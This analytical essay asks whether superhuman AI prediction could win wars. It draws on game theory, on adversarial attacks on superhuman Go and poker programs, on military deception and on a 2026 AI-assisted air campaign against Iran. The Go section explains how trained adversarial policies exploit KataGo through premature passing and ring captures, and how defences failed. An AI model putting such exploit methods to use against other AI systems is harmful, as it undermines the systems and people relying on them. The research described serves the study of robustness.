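### When the attacker covers both roads

Randomness protects a defender only if the attacker has to choose. In an invented example, a convoy carries 100 tonnes of supplies along either a good road or a rough track. The table shows how many tonnes arrive on average.

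| Convoy's choice | Ambush on the road | Ambush on the track | Ambushes on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the road | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Always the track | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 10 |

If the attacker has one ambush party and can predict the route, the convoy does best to use the road and delivers 20 tonnes. If it chooses its route by coin toss, it delivers 50 tonnes on average wherever the ambush is, 30 more than when it is predictable. If the attacker has two parties, the convoy should always take the road, because tossing a coin halves what it delivers.

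Scriven analysed the same contest from the defender's side. In his Cold War example, the Soviet Union might attack either New York or Los Angeles. The United States has enough missile defences to give one city a 75 per cent chance of surviving, but if it divides them, each city has only a 5 per cent chance. If it guesses which city to protect, the attacked city has a 37.5 per cent chance of surviving. If the Soviet Union adds three more cities to its possible targets, that chance drops to 15 per cent. With enough missiles to defend all five cities fully, the United States could raise it back to 75 per cent without predicting any better.

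If a defender picks one of n options at random, each equally likely, and the attacker can cover m of them, the attacker catches him with probability m/n. A superhuman modeller can't improve on this by predicting the choice, but it may find that the defender has fewer real options than he thinks. For example, ten roads offer little protection if they all lead to one bridge. The choice also stays secret only until the defender acts on it, when the attacker can see from the air which road the trucks have taken.

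### Players who learn from each other

Most opponents watch each other, learn and adjust rather than choosing their moves at random. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proves that even two very intelligent opponents can fail to become good at predicting each other, however they learn.

Foster and Young considered players who repeat a game like matching pennies, each knowing his own payoffs but not exactly the other's. Suppose the predictor earns 1.1 for matching heads and 1 for matching tails. He is indifferent between the two only if he thinks the other player will choose heads with probability 1/2.1, or about 0.476. If he thinks it is 0.48, he should play heads every time, and if he thinks it is 0.47, tails every time. A rational player will therefore almost always have a definite best choice. If both players could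 predict well, each would know what the other was about to do, and the one about to lose would change his move, making the other's prediction wrong. Foster and Young showed that however much experience the players gain, at least one player's forecasts will be far from the true probabilities some of the time.

The theorem assumes that both players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves. It does not require both to fail at prediction, so a superhuman modeller might predict a human staff well while the staff fails to predict it. The modeller could also learn about the staff's aims from intercepted messages, which the players in the theorem don't have. The result applies more directly to a war between two sides with equally capable AIs.

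### Inventions that nobody has made yet

An enemy may also escape prediction by thinking of something new. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that people can't scientifically predict what they will learn only later. Anyone who could describe next year's discovery today would already have made it. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and he applied the argument to calculating machines as well as to people. He still accepted some social predictions, such as economists' forecasts that certain conditions would lead to certain developments.

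Popper's argument may not protect an opponent from a stronger modeller, because it says that a predictor cannot foresee its own discoveries, whereas an attacker needs to foresee the enemy's. If the attacker's AI has already thought of a new tactic, it can consider whether the enemy will think of it too. Something like this happened with the strips of metal foil that bombers dropped to confuse radar. Britain and Germany each developed them in secret, and each held back from using them for fear that the other would copy the idea. Britain finally used them against Hamburg in July 1943 and lost only 12 of 791 bombers on the first night. German night fighters then adopted tactics that relied less on the radars the foil had disrupted.

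An AI can think of an invention before the enemy does without knowing when the enemy will think of it. It might find forty ways the enemy could counter a new weapon, but only be able to estimate the probability of each. It might also miss an improvised method that depends on local knowledge, such as what a particular village has in its sheds. Popper's argument still applies to the AI's own future ideas, so if those ideas will change how the war develops, the AI can't forecast the whole course of the war.

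### Programs that win without reading their opponents

Computer programs have beaten experts at several games of hidden information, mostly by searching for a strategy that is hard to exploit rather than trying to work out what a particular opponent was thinking. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an ideal strategy of this kind guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

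In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four leading professionals and won clearly. It calculated how often to bluff, call and fold so that an opponent who knew its habits would gain as little as possible. The professionals compared notes each evening to look for weaknesses, and overnight Libratus worked out better replies to the unusual bet sizes they had been using most. It used their behaviour to find gaps in its own strategy and did not need to predict their next bets.

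Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces. DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, won 84 per cent of 50 ranked online games against experts. It learned by playing itself, varied where it placed its pieces, and bluffed. Yet *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), which presents a newer program called Ataraxos, says that no earlier program had reached the level of the best human players. Ataraxos combines learning from self-play with search during the game.

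Other programs have since become superhuman at similar games. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces could move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that a program called Obscuro, running on an ordinary computer, plays it better than any human. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game in which players explore a hidden map and capture territory. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, so they still won 26 and 36 per cent of their games against it.

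Trying to be unpredictable has little effect against a program that does not rely on prediction. These results therefore count against the idea that a weaker side can always avoid defeat by randomising. Randomising gives it the best result its position allows, which may still be a defeat.

The guarantee depends on known rules and two players with opposite interests. In war, nobody has a complete list of the possible moves, several parties take part, and both sides may prefer a settlement to more fighting. A program can also be easier to exploit than it looks. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling found that a well-chosen attack could make several leading poker programs lose more than they would by folding every hand.

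### How a weak player beat a superhuman program

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Programs have played it far better than people for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The attacker learned by playing fixed copies of KataGo, starting with random play against early versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position and use the network's move ratings, but had no access to its internal workings.

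The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

They repeated the training against this protected version and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before the capture. More calculation helped, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour even on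 a powerful home computer.

Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. An expert player on the team studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without computer assistance. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For one of the others, they trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker with that used to train the program it beat.

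| Defence | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| Rule against early passing | Ring | 4,096 | 96% | 14% |
| Training on examples, to December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New version of the ring | 512 | 81% | Less than 5% |
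| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

Their other defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and the ring attack beat that too. The defended programs usually resisted the attacks they had trained against but failed against new ones. To a human player, most of the new attacks were minor variations on the ring.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself may never face an opponent that plays differently, and so may learn a rule that works in every training game but fails elsewhere. A war-planning AI trained by fighting copies of itself could have the same weakness.

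A real enemy would find such an attack harder to develop. Wang and colleagues could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo without limit, but an enemy staff would rarely have a copy of the attacker's AI and could learn only from the battles it survived. Their attacker also did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But people learned the underlying idea and used it to beat those programs, so a weakness found in a public model might help an enemy against a secret one. The defences also increased the resources needed for an attack, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit.

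The Go results show that a system can be superhuman on average and still perform badly in situations an opponent chooses. Forecasting contests can't detect this weakness, because when a forecaster predicts something like the price of oil, no opponent is looking for the questions the forecaster is most likely to get wrong. An enemy who found one reliable blind spot would try to exploit it throughout the war.

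### False evidence

An opponent can also attack the data. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (Roque, 2018) lists the adversary as a source of uncertainty, alongside faulty tools, bad methods, analysts' mistakes and facts that nobody knows. Roque notes that these can combine, for example when an adversary exploits an analyst's bias and leads him to set up a worthless test.

How much false evidence helps depends on whether the modeller expects it. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack in the north or the south. If he plans to attack in the north, aerial photographs show tanks there 90 per cent of the time. If he plans to attack in the south, they show tanks in the north only 10 per cent of the time. The chance of a northern attack once tanks appear there is

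0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose that before half of his southern attacks, the enemy puts dummy tanks in the north that photograph as well as real ones. Tanks then appear in the north before 50 per cent of southern attacks, and the chance falls to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64

If the enemy always uses dummies, the figure is 0.5 and the photographs are worthless. A modeller who knows how often the enemy uses dummies can then ignore the photographs and be no worse off than without them, but one who still believes the 0.9 figure may send its forces to the wrong place.

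In 1944 the Allies used radio traffic, dummy equipment and double agents to invent an army group that seemed ready to invade France near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces there for weeks after the real landings in Normandy. The Allies were reading many German messages, so they could check that the Germans believed the story.

A superhuman modeller would be harder to fool in this way, because it could compare the photographs with fuel deliveries, radio traffic and the tracks in the mud. The enemy would have to keep all the false evidence consistent, which gets harder with every source the modeller can check. But if the modeller learns from data the enemy can alter, he can influence what it learns, and he needs to find only one source that it relies on too heavily.

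Early military software mostly ignored the problem. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, note that capable adversaries conceal their plans and use deception, but that CADET, the Army's planning program, did not reason about either. In a blind comparison, nine officers gave CADET's plans an average grade of 4.2 out of 10 and human staffs' plans 4.4. The officers never felt that CADET paid too little attention to the enemy, although it did not look ahead and only applied stored rules about likely reactions. A plan can therefore seem to anticipate the enemy even if it cannot cope with deception.

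### Can prediction replace taking part?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, offer a more general reason to doubt that a stronger modeller would win. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its designers train and test it as though the world would not respond to it. In that approach, the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ after action a is a fixed number, P(s′ | s, a). Once the AI is in use, other people and systems learn its general policy, π, and adapt to it, so the true chance depends on π as well:

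P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a)

The AI then performs differently from how it did in training. Trivedi and colleagues argue that one-sided optimisation therefore undermines itself. The more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the faster they change that behaviour, and a more capable AI gives them a stronger reason to do so.

They give four reasons for rejecting the obvious reply that a better AI could predict these adaptations too. A powerful new AI creates situations that no past data describe. People may change their behaviour because they expect the AI to predict it. There are also too many possible combinations of people, institutions and other AIs to model, and simplifying the problem by treating everyone else as fixed repeats the original mistake. Finally, even perfect prediction would not give an AI the right to decide for people in an open society, who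 expect to supply their own information and contest decisions.

The argument is convincing for an AI trained in an environment that doesn't react to it. But Trivedi and colleagues describe the extreme case as an AI that can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment, so by definition it will misjudge that response. A superhuman modeller need not have this defect, because its designers could train it against opponents who adapt, which is close to what Trivedi and colleagues recommend.

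A new situation does not always defeat a strong player. Libratus beat poker professionals even though they tried some bets it had never seen. A modeller may also forecast a total without tracking every combination of individuals, as people do with traffic. Fixed-point forecasts, which account for how people will react to them, can sometimes remain accurate after everyone has reacted.

Whether exploitation undermines itself depends on who adapts faster. If an enemy needs thirty days to counter each new method of attack and the attacker's AI needs ten to find another, the attacker always has a method that works. If the enemy needs only five days, the attacker has a working method half the time. Trivedi and colleagues observe that AI developers can change a system within days, while institutions may take months or years to respond. They present this as a danger for cooperation, but in a war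 it would favour the side with the better AI. Their examples of self-defeating optimisation, such as pricing algorithms that settle on high prices together, mostly involve harm to society as a whole and don't show that a much stronger party would fail to get what it wanted.

Their point about consent has less force against an attacker willing to rule by fear. It matters more if he needs people to do things he can't easily force or check, such as running a hospital or reporting honestly on a harvest. EBO often aimed at results of that kind. People who resent their treatment can comply in ways that defeat the purpose, such as working slowly or filing false reports. If he negotiated with them, he might learn what they would accept, which they would have no reason to reveal if he only watched them.

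## What did the AI-assisted campaign against Iran in 2026 show?

In 2026 the United States fought an air war against Iran in which AI software helped choose the targets. Iran had spent two decades preparing for the loss of its leaders. The bombing killed its supreme leader on the first day and destroyed a great deal, but nine months later Iran's government had still not accepted American terms.

### From February to December

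The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. An air strike killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. Instead, an 88-member assembly named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. and Israeli Military Campaign Tests Limits of Air Power*. Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbouring Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supply.

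Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (the American code name for the campaign) traces the attempts to end the war. Iran rejected a ceasefire proposal in March. A ceasefire in April paused the main fighting but left the strait contested. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding, but three weeks later Iran began attacking merchant ships again. Associated Press' *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack* (2026) reported on 11 July that American strikes had resumed and that Iran had again declared the strait closed. The United States then blockaded Iranian ports.

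Swan, Schmitt and Bergman reported in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates* that by early December fighting over the strait was at its most intense since the summer. Iranian drones and missiles had hit at least 15 merchant ships in the second half of November. American aircraft were attacking launch sites along the coast almost every other day without slowing the Iranian attacks. Iran's economy was severely strained, but American intelligence reports gave no sign that its leaders intended to give in. On 3 December, CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* quoted Trump as saying that the United States could end the war "very quickly".

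Iran had made the strait dangerous and expensive to use, but had not fully closed it or stopped the region's oil exports. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* gives tracking data from late November showing 5.4 crossings a day, about 6 per cent of the normal number. But the US military said that more than 4,000 merchant ships had crossed under its protection in recent months. Both figures could be right if many of the escorted ships had switched off the transponders that trackers rely on. AVDD's *Strait of Hormuz SITREP* cites an estimate by the consultancy Rystad Energy that the region's oil flows, some of which travel by pipeline, almost returned to their pre-war level in October, then fell by about 20 per cent in early November.

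### Thirteen thousand targets

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American side of the campaign, published running totals of the targets it had struck. The table combines these totals with the figure that General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, announced for the first 24 hours.

| Days since the start | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
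| 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | More than 1,250 | 250 |
| 13 | About 6,000 | 430 |
| 29 | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 | More than 13,000 | 220 |

The daily averages are rough, because most of the totals are minimums. The two-day figure comes from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Some press reports differ from the official count. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the total reached 13,000 after one month, but CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives that figure on 6 April, and CENTCOM had reported only 11,000 on 28 March. Some early stories counted strikes instead of targets. The totals exclude Israel's attacks, which The Indian Express' *In Iran, US and Israeli air power has been successful* puts at over 10,000 air strikes, including some in Lebanon.

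A count of targets covers only the first step in an effects-based plan. The fact sheets also list flights and damaged ships, but they don't report how far the strikes had weakened Iran's control of its forces or changed its leaders' minds.

### What the software did

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, helped American commanders find targets at this pace. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that the current system combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence about enemy troops, then offers a commander options for striking a target. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, lets officers question the system in ordinary language.

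News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites people familiar with the programme, who told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude produced hundreds of possible targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. They said Maven also analysed the results of strikes. Hours before the bombing began, Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they had six months to replace it.

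Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, collected commanders' claims about AI's benefits in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said that intelligence now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. Both were assessing their own campaign, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

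These descriptions include no forecasts of who would succeed Khamenei, whether Iranians would rebel, or how long their government would hold out, though a secret program may have attempted them. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. Maven was therefore much less ambitious than COMPOEX, the earlier system that simulated a whole society, but Maven worked far faster and was used in a real war.

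AI also did not prevent a mistaken strike on the first day, which killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, at a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November. If the reports are right, part of the cause was the same as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that an AI which copies existing procedures can repeat the error faster.

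The physical damage may also have been smaller than the totals suggest. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous blogger Secretary of Defense Rock (2026), relays a Washington Post report about a confidential CIA assessment, which estimated that after weeks of bombing, Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles. Trump had said that 18 or 19 per cent of its missile capability remained. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. A target list contains only what the attacker has found, so it can run out while the enemy still has many launchers.

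### A defence designed in 2005

Iranian planners had expected an attack on their leaders long before Maven existed. In 2005 a strategy centre of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force charged with protecting the regime, formalised what it called the mosaic defence. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, describe this as a decentralised command structure designed to survive the killing of the country's leaders. Local commanders who already know their objectives can keep fighting when orders stop coming. As the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister said his country had had "two decades to study defeats of the U.S. military" in neighbouring states.

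The mosaic defence is counter-adaptation, but it only required the Iranians to expect that a stronger air force would attack the leadership first, as Warden had recommended in 1995. They did not have to react quickly to American moves, or know when an attack would come or how the attacker's software would choose targets.

Some invented figures show how decentralisation helps. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling any headquarters he strikes. A force with one headquarters has a 10 per cent chance of keeping it. If the force instead has thirty commands that can each fight alone, and the attacker strikes them all, about three should survive. If the strikes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one command survives is

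1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

Three commands could not stop an invasion, but they could fire at tankers. Better intelligence would help the attacker. If he had a 99 per cent chance of disabling each headquarters, he would disable all thirty about 74 per cent of the time. But he would also have to find the deputies who took over.

A good analyst could have predicted much of this, because foreign specialists had written about the mosaic defence for years. According to the US Air Force's doctrine of August 2025, quoted in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, attacks on leaders work best against a single charismatic ruler who is hard to replace, or against a rigid hierarchy. *Strategic Attack on Iran* argues that when institutions share authority, killing the ruler leads to a succession instead of a collapse.

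The successor's actions were harder to predict. According to Just Security, Mojtaba Khamenei is at least as hardline as his father, and the Revolutionary Guard may have gained authority. Bucy (2026) writes in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* that the Tehran the world knew died with the elder Khamenei. So the strike probably had a large political effect, but not the one the attackers wanted. It may also have made peace harder to negotiate. American forces have often avoided killing national leaders so that somebody with authority remains to make peace. By December 2026, mediators were complaining that they had no direct access to Mojtaba Khamenei, who kept rejecting compromises after talks seemed to have made progress.

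Iran's strategy also depended on a forecast of its enemies' politics. Shuker and Milburn argue that Iran planned to survive and make the war harder for its enemies to sustain, until the outcome depended on whether the American and Israeli governments would keep fighting. According to Israeli intelligence, many Iranian leaders thought after the Republicans' losses in the November elections that American voters would not tolerate another long campaign. That judgment could be mistaken, as American leaders' judgments about Iran's leaders had been.

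### The warning about Hormuz

Closing the strait was Iran's most damaging response, and the US military had for decades identified it as the key risk of a war with Iran. Yet two officials familiar with the early planning said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to do it. The officials thought the United States could probably have kept the strait open by placing naval forces there from the start. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said "it took a while for them to understand how big" the risk was. Just Security reports that American military leaders had anticipated the closure but politicians rejected the premise.

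The military had already forecast the closure, but the forecast did not change the plan. This weakens the view that EBO failed because of ignorance. A superhuman modeller that predicted the closure would have added little, unless its record was so good that politicians found its forecasts harder to ignore. The episode also weakens the claim that nobody can predict an enemy's reactions. Iran could not win control of the air, but it could threaten ships from its own coast with cheap weapons, so its choice was fairly predictable.

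The warning probably looks clearer now than it did in February. Planners can list a risk without judging it likely. Iran had threatened to close the strait before without doing so, and had left it open during its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. A politician could reasonably have doubted that Iran would close it this time, but would still have needed a plan in case it did.

The assumption about Hormuz was one of several poor ones. Just Security lists six assumptions that the campaign appears to have relied on and says that none proved correct. The table's last column adds evidence that was available when the war began.

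| Apparent assumption | What happened | Reason for doubt at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Killing Khamenei would destabilise the regime or start a revolt | His son succeeded him, and no revolt followed | Iran had designed its command to survive such a loss |
| Attacks could end Iran's nuclear capability | Nobody has verified where its enriched uranium is | Planners did not know where it was beforehand either |
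| Iran would see the operation as limited | It fought as though its survival was at stake | The operation began by killing its ruler |
| Iran would not close the strait | It did | Decades of military warnings |
| The war would not spread to the Gulf states | Iran attacked several of them | Iran had fired at an American base in Qatar in June 2025 |
| Destroying weapons would bring concessions | No lasting agreement followed | Air Force doctrine says that air attack alone is unlikely to be enough |

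Just Security inferred these assumptions from what leaders said and did. The planning papers are still secret, and some officers probably shared few of the assumptions. American commanders had spoken publicly of destroying missiles, drones and ships, but had not promised to remove the government.

During the first week, several people also publicly doubted that bombing would bring a new government. On 2 March, the Israeli general Eran Ortal said in The Media Line's *2 Endgames Emerge as US-Israel Strikes Reshape Iran's Military Posture* that there was "no precedent for regime change through an air campaign". Two days later, a scholar of international relations argued in Salon's *Does the US have an endgame in Iran?* (2026) that bombing destroys military power but does not produce a more cooperative government.

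Forecasts like these require little beyond the historical record. Laplace's rule of succession, an old rule of thumb for estimating a chance from a short record, gives

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

If air power alone had failed to change a government in ten earlier attempts, the rule would put the chance of success in the eleventh at 1/12, or about 8 per cent. That estimate depends on which campaigns count as attempts, and Iran in 2026 differed from earlier cases. The Media Line reported that Iranians were celebrating Khamenei's death in the streets, which made a revolt seem more likely. People also tend to quote the forecasts that came true, so these examples don't show how accurate experts were in general.

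### Was this a fair test of Warden's theory?

Some analysts recognised Warden's five rings in the campaign. *Strategic Paralysis and Escalatory Spillover*, an early brief from the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies, went through the rings one by one and called the operation a textbook case of attacking from the inside out. It did not judge whether this would work, but warned that Iran might hand authority to regional commanders and strike back in other ways.

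In August, Just Security wrote that the first night had followed the logic of parallel attack "to the letter", but that the shock faded because no air force can keep up such a rate of strikes. Five months of control of the air had caused great destruction but had not made Iran comply. Just Security attributed this partly to the attackers having struck the most valuable targets first. By killing Khamenei at the start, they had also used up their greatest threat before any bargaining began.

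A supporter of Warden could answer that the United States had tried only part of his plan. Warden ranked electricity and oil second only to leadership as targets. CENTCOM's published list of target types includes command centres, missile sites, ships and arms factories, but not power stations or refineries. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies describes strikes on energy facilities. But Swan and colleagues report that in December Netanyahu still wanted a campaign to obliterate Iran's energy infrastructure, so much of it must have survived. Officials warned that Netanyahu's most aggressive proposals could kill tens of thousands of people. Even if such a campaign shut down the country, the attackers would still have to guess whether its rulers would surrender.

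Deptula, who had helped to plan the 1991 air campaign, said in the Mitchell Institute podcast *Operation Epic Fury* on 4 March that the strategy looked coherent from what was public. In his view, the attackers seemed to want to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, destroy its missiles and weaken its power abroad, and their targets fitted those aims. He said the approach sought "systemic paralysis" instead of simple destruction, but he called it "another question entirely" whether the campaign would achieve the political results its leaders wanted.

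Because of that caution, later events don't refute him, but it also means he endorsed the plan without its last link. In the same podcast he said that planners must tie every attack to the highest political aim and should not let the number of targets struck drive their choices. Feldstein argues that leaders did the opposite and mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for progress towards victory.

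Just Security doubts that the attacks could be tied to a fixed political aim. At first the goal seemed to be a change of government. Within days the vice-president called that incidental to stopping a nuclear weapon, while the secretary of state stressed Iran's missiles and navy. Later the aims included reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open before the war. If leaders keep changing what they want to achieve, planners can't work out which actions to choose, even with a perfect model of Iran.

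Others think the campaign did much of what air power can do. Cooper said American forces had achieved their military objectives in less than forty days. A commentary in the Indian Express called the bombing effective and blamed political leaders who did not understand the limits of force. About three weeks into the war, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann argued that strategic bombing has never produced the quick victory its theorists promised, but has often had large effects that were delayed and indirect. If Iran eventually makes concessions, historians may find it as hard to separate the effects of the bombing, the blockade and the economic crisis as they did to explain Milošević's surrender in 1999.

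### What would count as evidence about better AI?

The war's outcome says little about whether a far more capable AI could predict a government's decisions, because there is no public evidence that anyone used AI to try. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let I stand for the view that EBO failed through ignorance, and E for the view that enemies are unpredictable. After the campaign's political failure, F, the odds between them are

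P(I | F) / P(E | F) = P(I) / P(E) × P(F | I) / P(F | E)

Suppose that, under both views, bombing with fast targeting software but no good model of Iranian politics had a 90 per cent chance of failing to produce the desired political result. The last fraction is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the odds do not change. The failure does count against a third view, that finding and striking targets faster would be enough.

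The warning about Hormuz is more useful evidence, because the two views differ over how likely it was to come true. If enemies' reactions were wholly unpredictable, as the strongest version of Mattis's claim holds, a decades-old forecast of Iran's main response would have had little chance of being right. The forecast was right, which is a reason to reject that version. However, analysts were forecasting which weapon a cornered government would use, which is easier than forecasting when it would accept terms. Military planners' warnings about the strait were no help in predicting how long the June memorandum would last.

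Researchers could learn more by testing a language model whose training ended before February 2026. They could give it only documents from before the war and ask for the probability of a revolt, a closure of the strait and a lasting agreement by December, both with and without the strike on Khamenei. They could score only the forecasts that assume the strike, because there was no war in which he survived to compare the others with. A good score on three or four linked questions could still be luck, so they would need to repeat the test on many other crises.

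## How much prediction would an attacker need?

An effects-based plan had to predict every link in its causal chain correctly before the attack began. An attacker has an easier task if he can use feedback, observing the result of each action and correcting the next one. When the Allies bombed Germany's synthetic oil plants in 1944, they did not have to forecast exactly how quickly each plant would recover, because they bombed it again whenever it reopened. How far feedback can replace prediction depends on how soon and how accurately the attacker learns the results of his actions, and on what he wants to achieve.

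### Correcting errors as they happen

In an invented example, a ship tries to follow a straight line in fog while wind and current push it one metre to the left or right at random every minute. Many of the pushes cancel out, so the ship's typical distance from the line (the square root of the average squared distance) grows only with the square root of the number of pushes. After 25 minutes, it is √25, or 5 metres.

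If the helmsman sees each push and steers back at once, only the latest push remains and the typical distance stays at 1 metre. If his position reaches him eight minutes late, he can correct every push except the latest and the eight before it. Nine uncorrected pushes give √9, or 3 metres. In general, with news d steps late,

typical error = √(d + 1)

The last column of the table covers a chaotic system, in which every uncorrected error also doubles at each step.

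| When the news arrives | Typical error if errors only add up | Typical error if errors also double at each step |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 1 |
| 3 steps late | 2 | 9 |
| 8 steps late | 3 | 296 |
| 15 steps late | 4 | 38,000 |
| Not within 25 steps | 5 | 19 million |

Delay does far more damage in the chaotic system, but with immediate news the helmsman does equally well in both.

He has to forecast roughly what turning the wheel will do, but he never forecasts the wind. In the ordinary system, if all his corrections are 50% too small or 50% too large, the typical error rises only from 1 metre to 1.15. The direction matters much more. If he steers the wrong way, even with corrections a tenth of the right size, the typical error after 25 minutes is about 23.5 metres, far worse than if he had left the wheel alone. An attacker who thinks his attacks frighten people, when they actually anger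 them, makes the same mistake until he notices.

A helmsman who gets information late also has to remember recent corrections whose effects he can't yet see. When a shower responds slowly, people often forget that they have already turned up the hot tap, and they keep turning it until the water scalds them.

### Steering a chaotic system

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to hold a chaotic system on a regular path with small, frequent corrections. A chaotic system never settles into a repeating path, but it keeps passing close to paths that it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. These paths are unstable, so any small deviation grows until the system leaves the path.

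Their controller works from records of the system's behaviour and needs no equations for it. It first records the system for a while, finds some of these paths in the records and picks the most useful one. It measures how quickly the system moves away from that path, and how far a small turn of some available knob shifts the path. It then waits until the system happens to come close to the path, and from then on turns the knob slightly in each cycle to cancel the latest departure.

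In a simplified case, the distance x from the path doubles with every cycle and the controller can add a nudge u:

next distance = 2x + u

Setting u to −2x brings the next distance to zero. If the largest possible nudge is 0.01, this works only when the system is within 0.005 of the path. A system that spends its time evenly over a range of length 1 is within that distance in about one cycle in a hundred, so the controller may have to wait a hundred cycles or more. If the largest possible nudge is halved, the system is close enough half as often.

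Ott and colleagues tested the method on a simple pair of chaotic equations, and the average wait grew roughly as they had calculated. When they added noise, the system stayed near the chosen path most of the time, but an unusually large disturbance sometimes pushed it off, and the controller had to wait for it to return. Within months, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system between two such paths at will.

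Chaos can help a controller, because small nudges can move a chaotic system onto many different paths, while a steadier system barely responds to them. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable systems".

War differs greatly from the systems this method controls. The method needs a long record of a system that keeps returning to roughly the same states, which a government at war does not do. It can hold the system only on a path the system could already follow. The review *The control of chaos* covers ways of bringing a system to a chosen state, but only within its existing range of behaviour. The equations also didn't include an opponent trying to defeat the controller.

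An attacker would also have to keep making corrections. AI Impacts gives the example of the weather, which people can influence a little by seeding clouds. Anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust their methods every day as new uncertainties grew.

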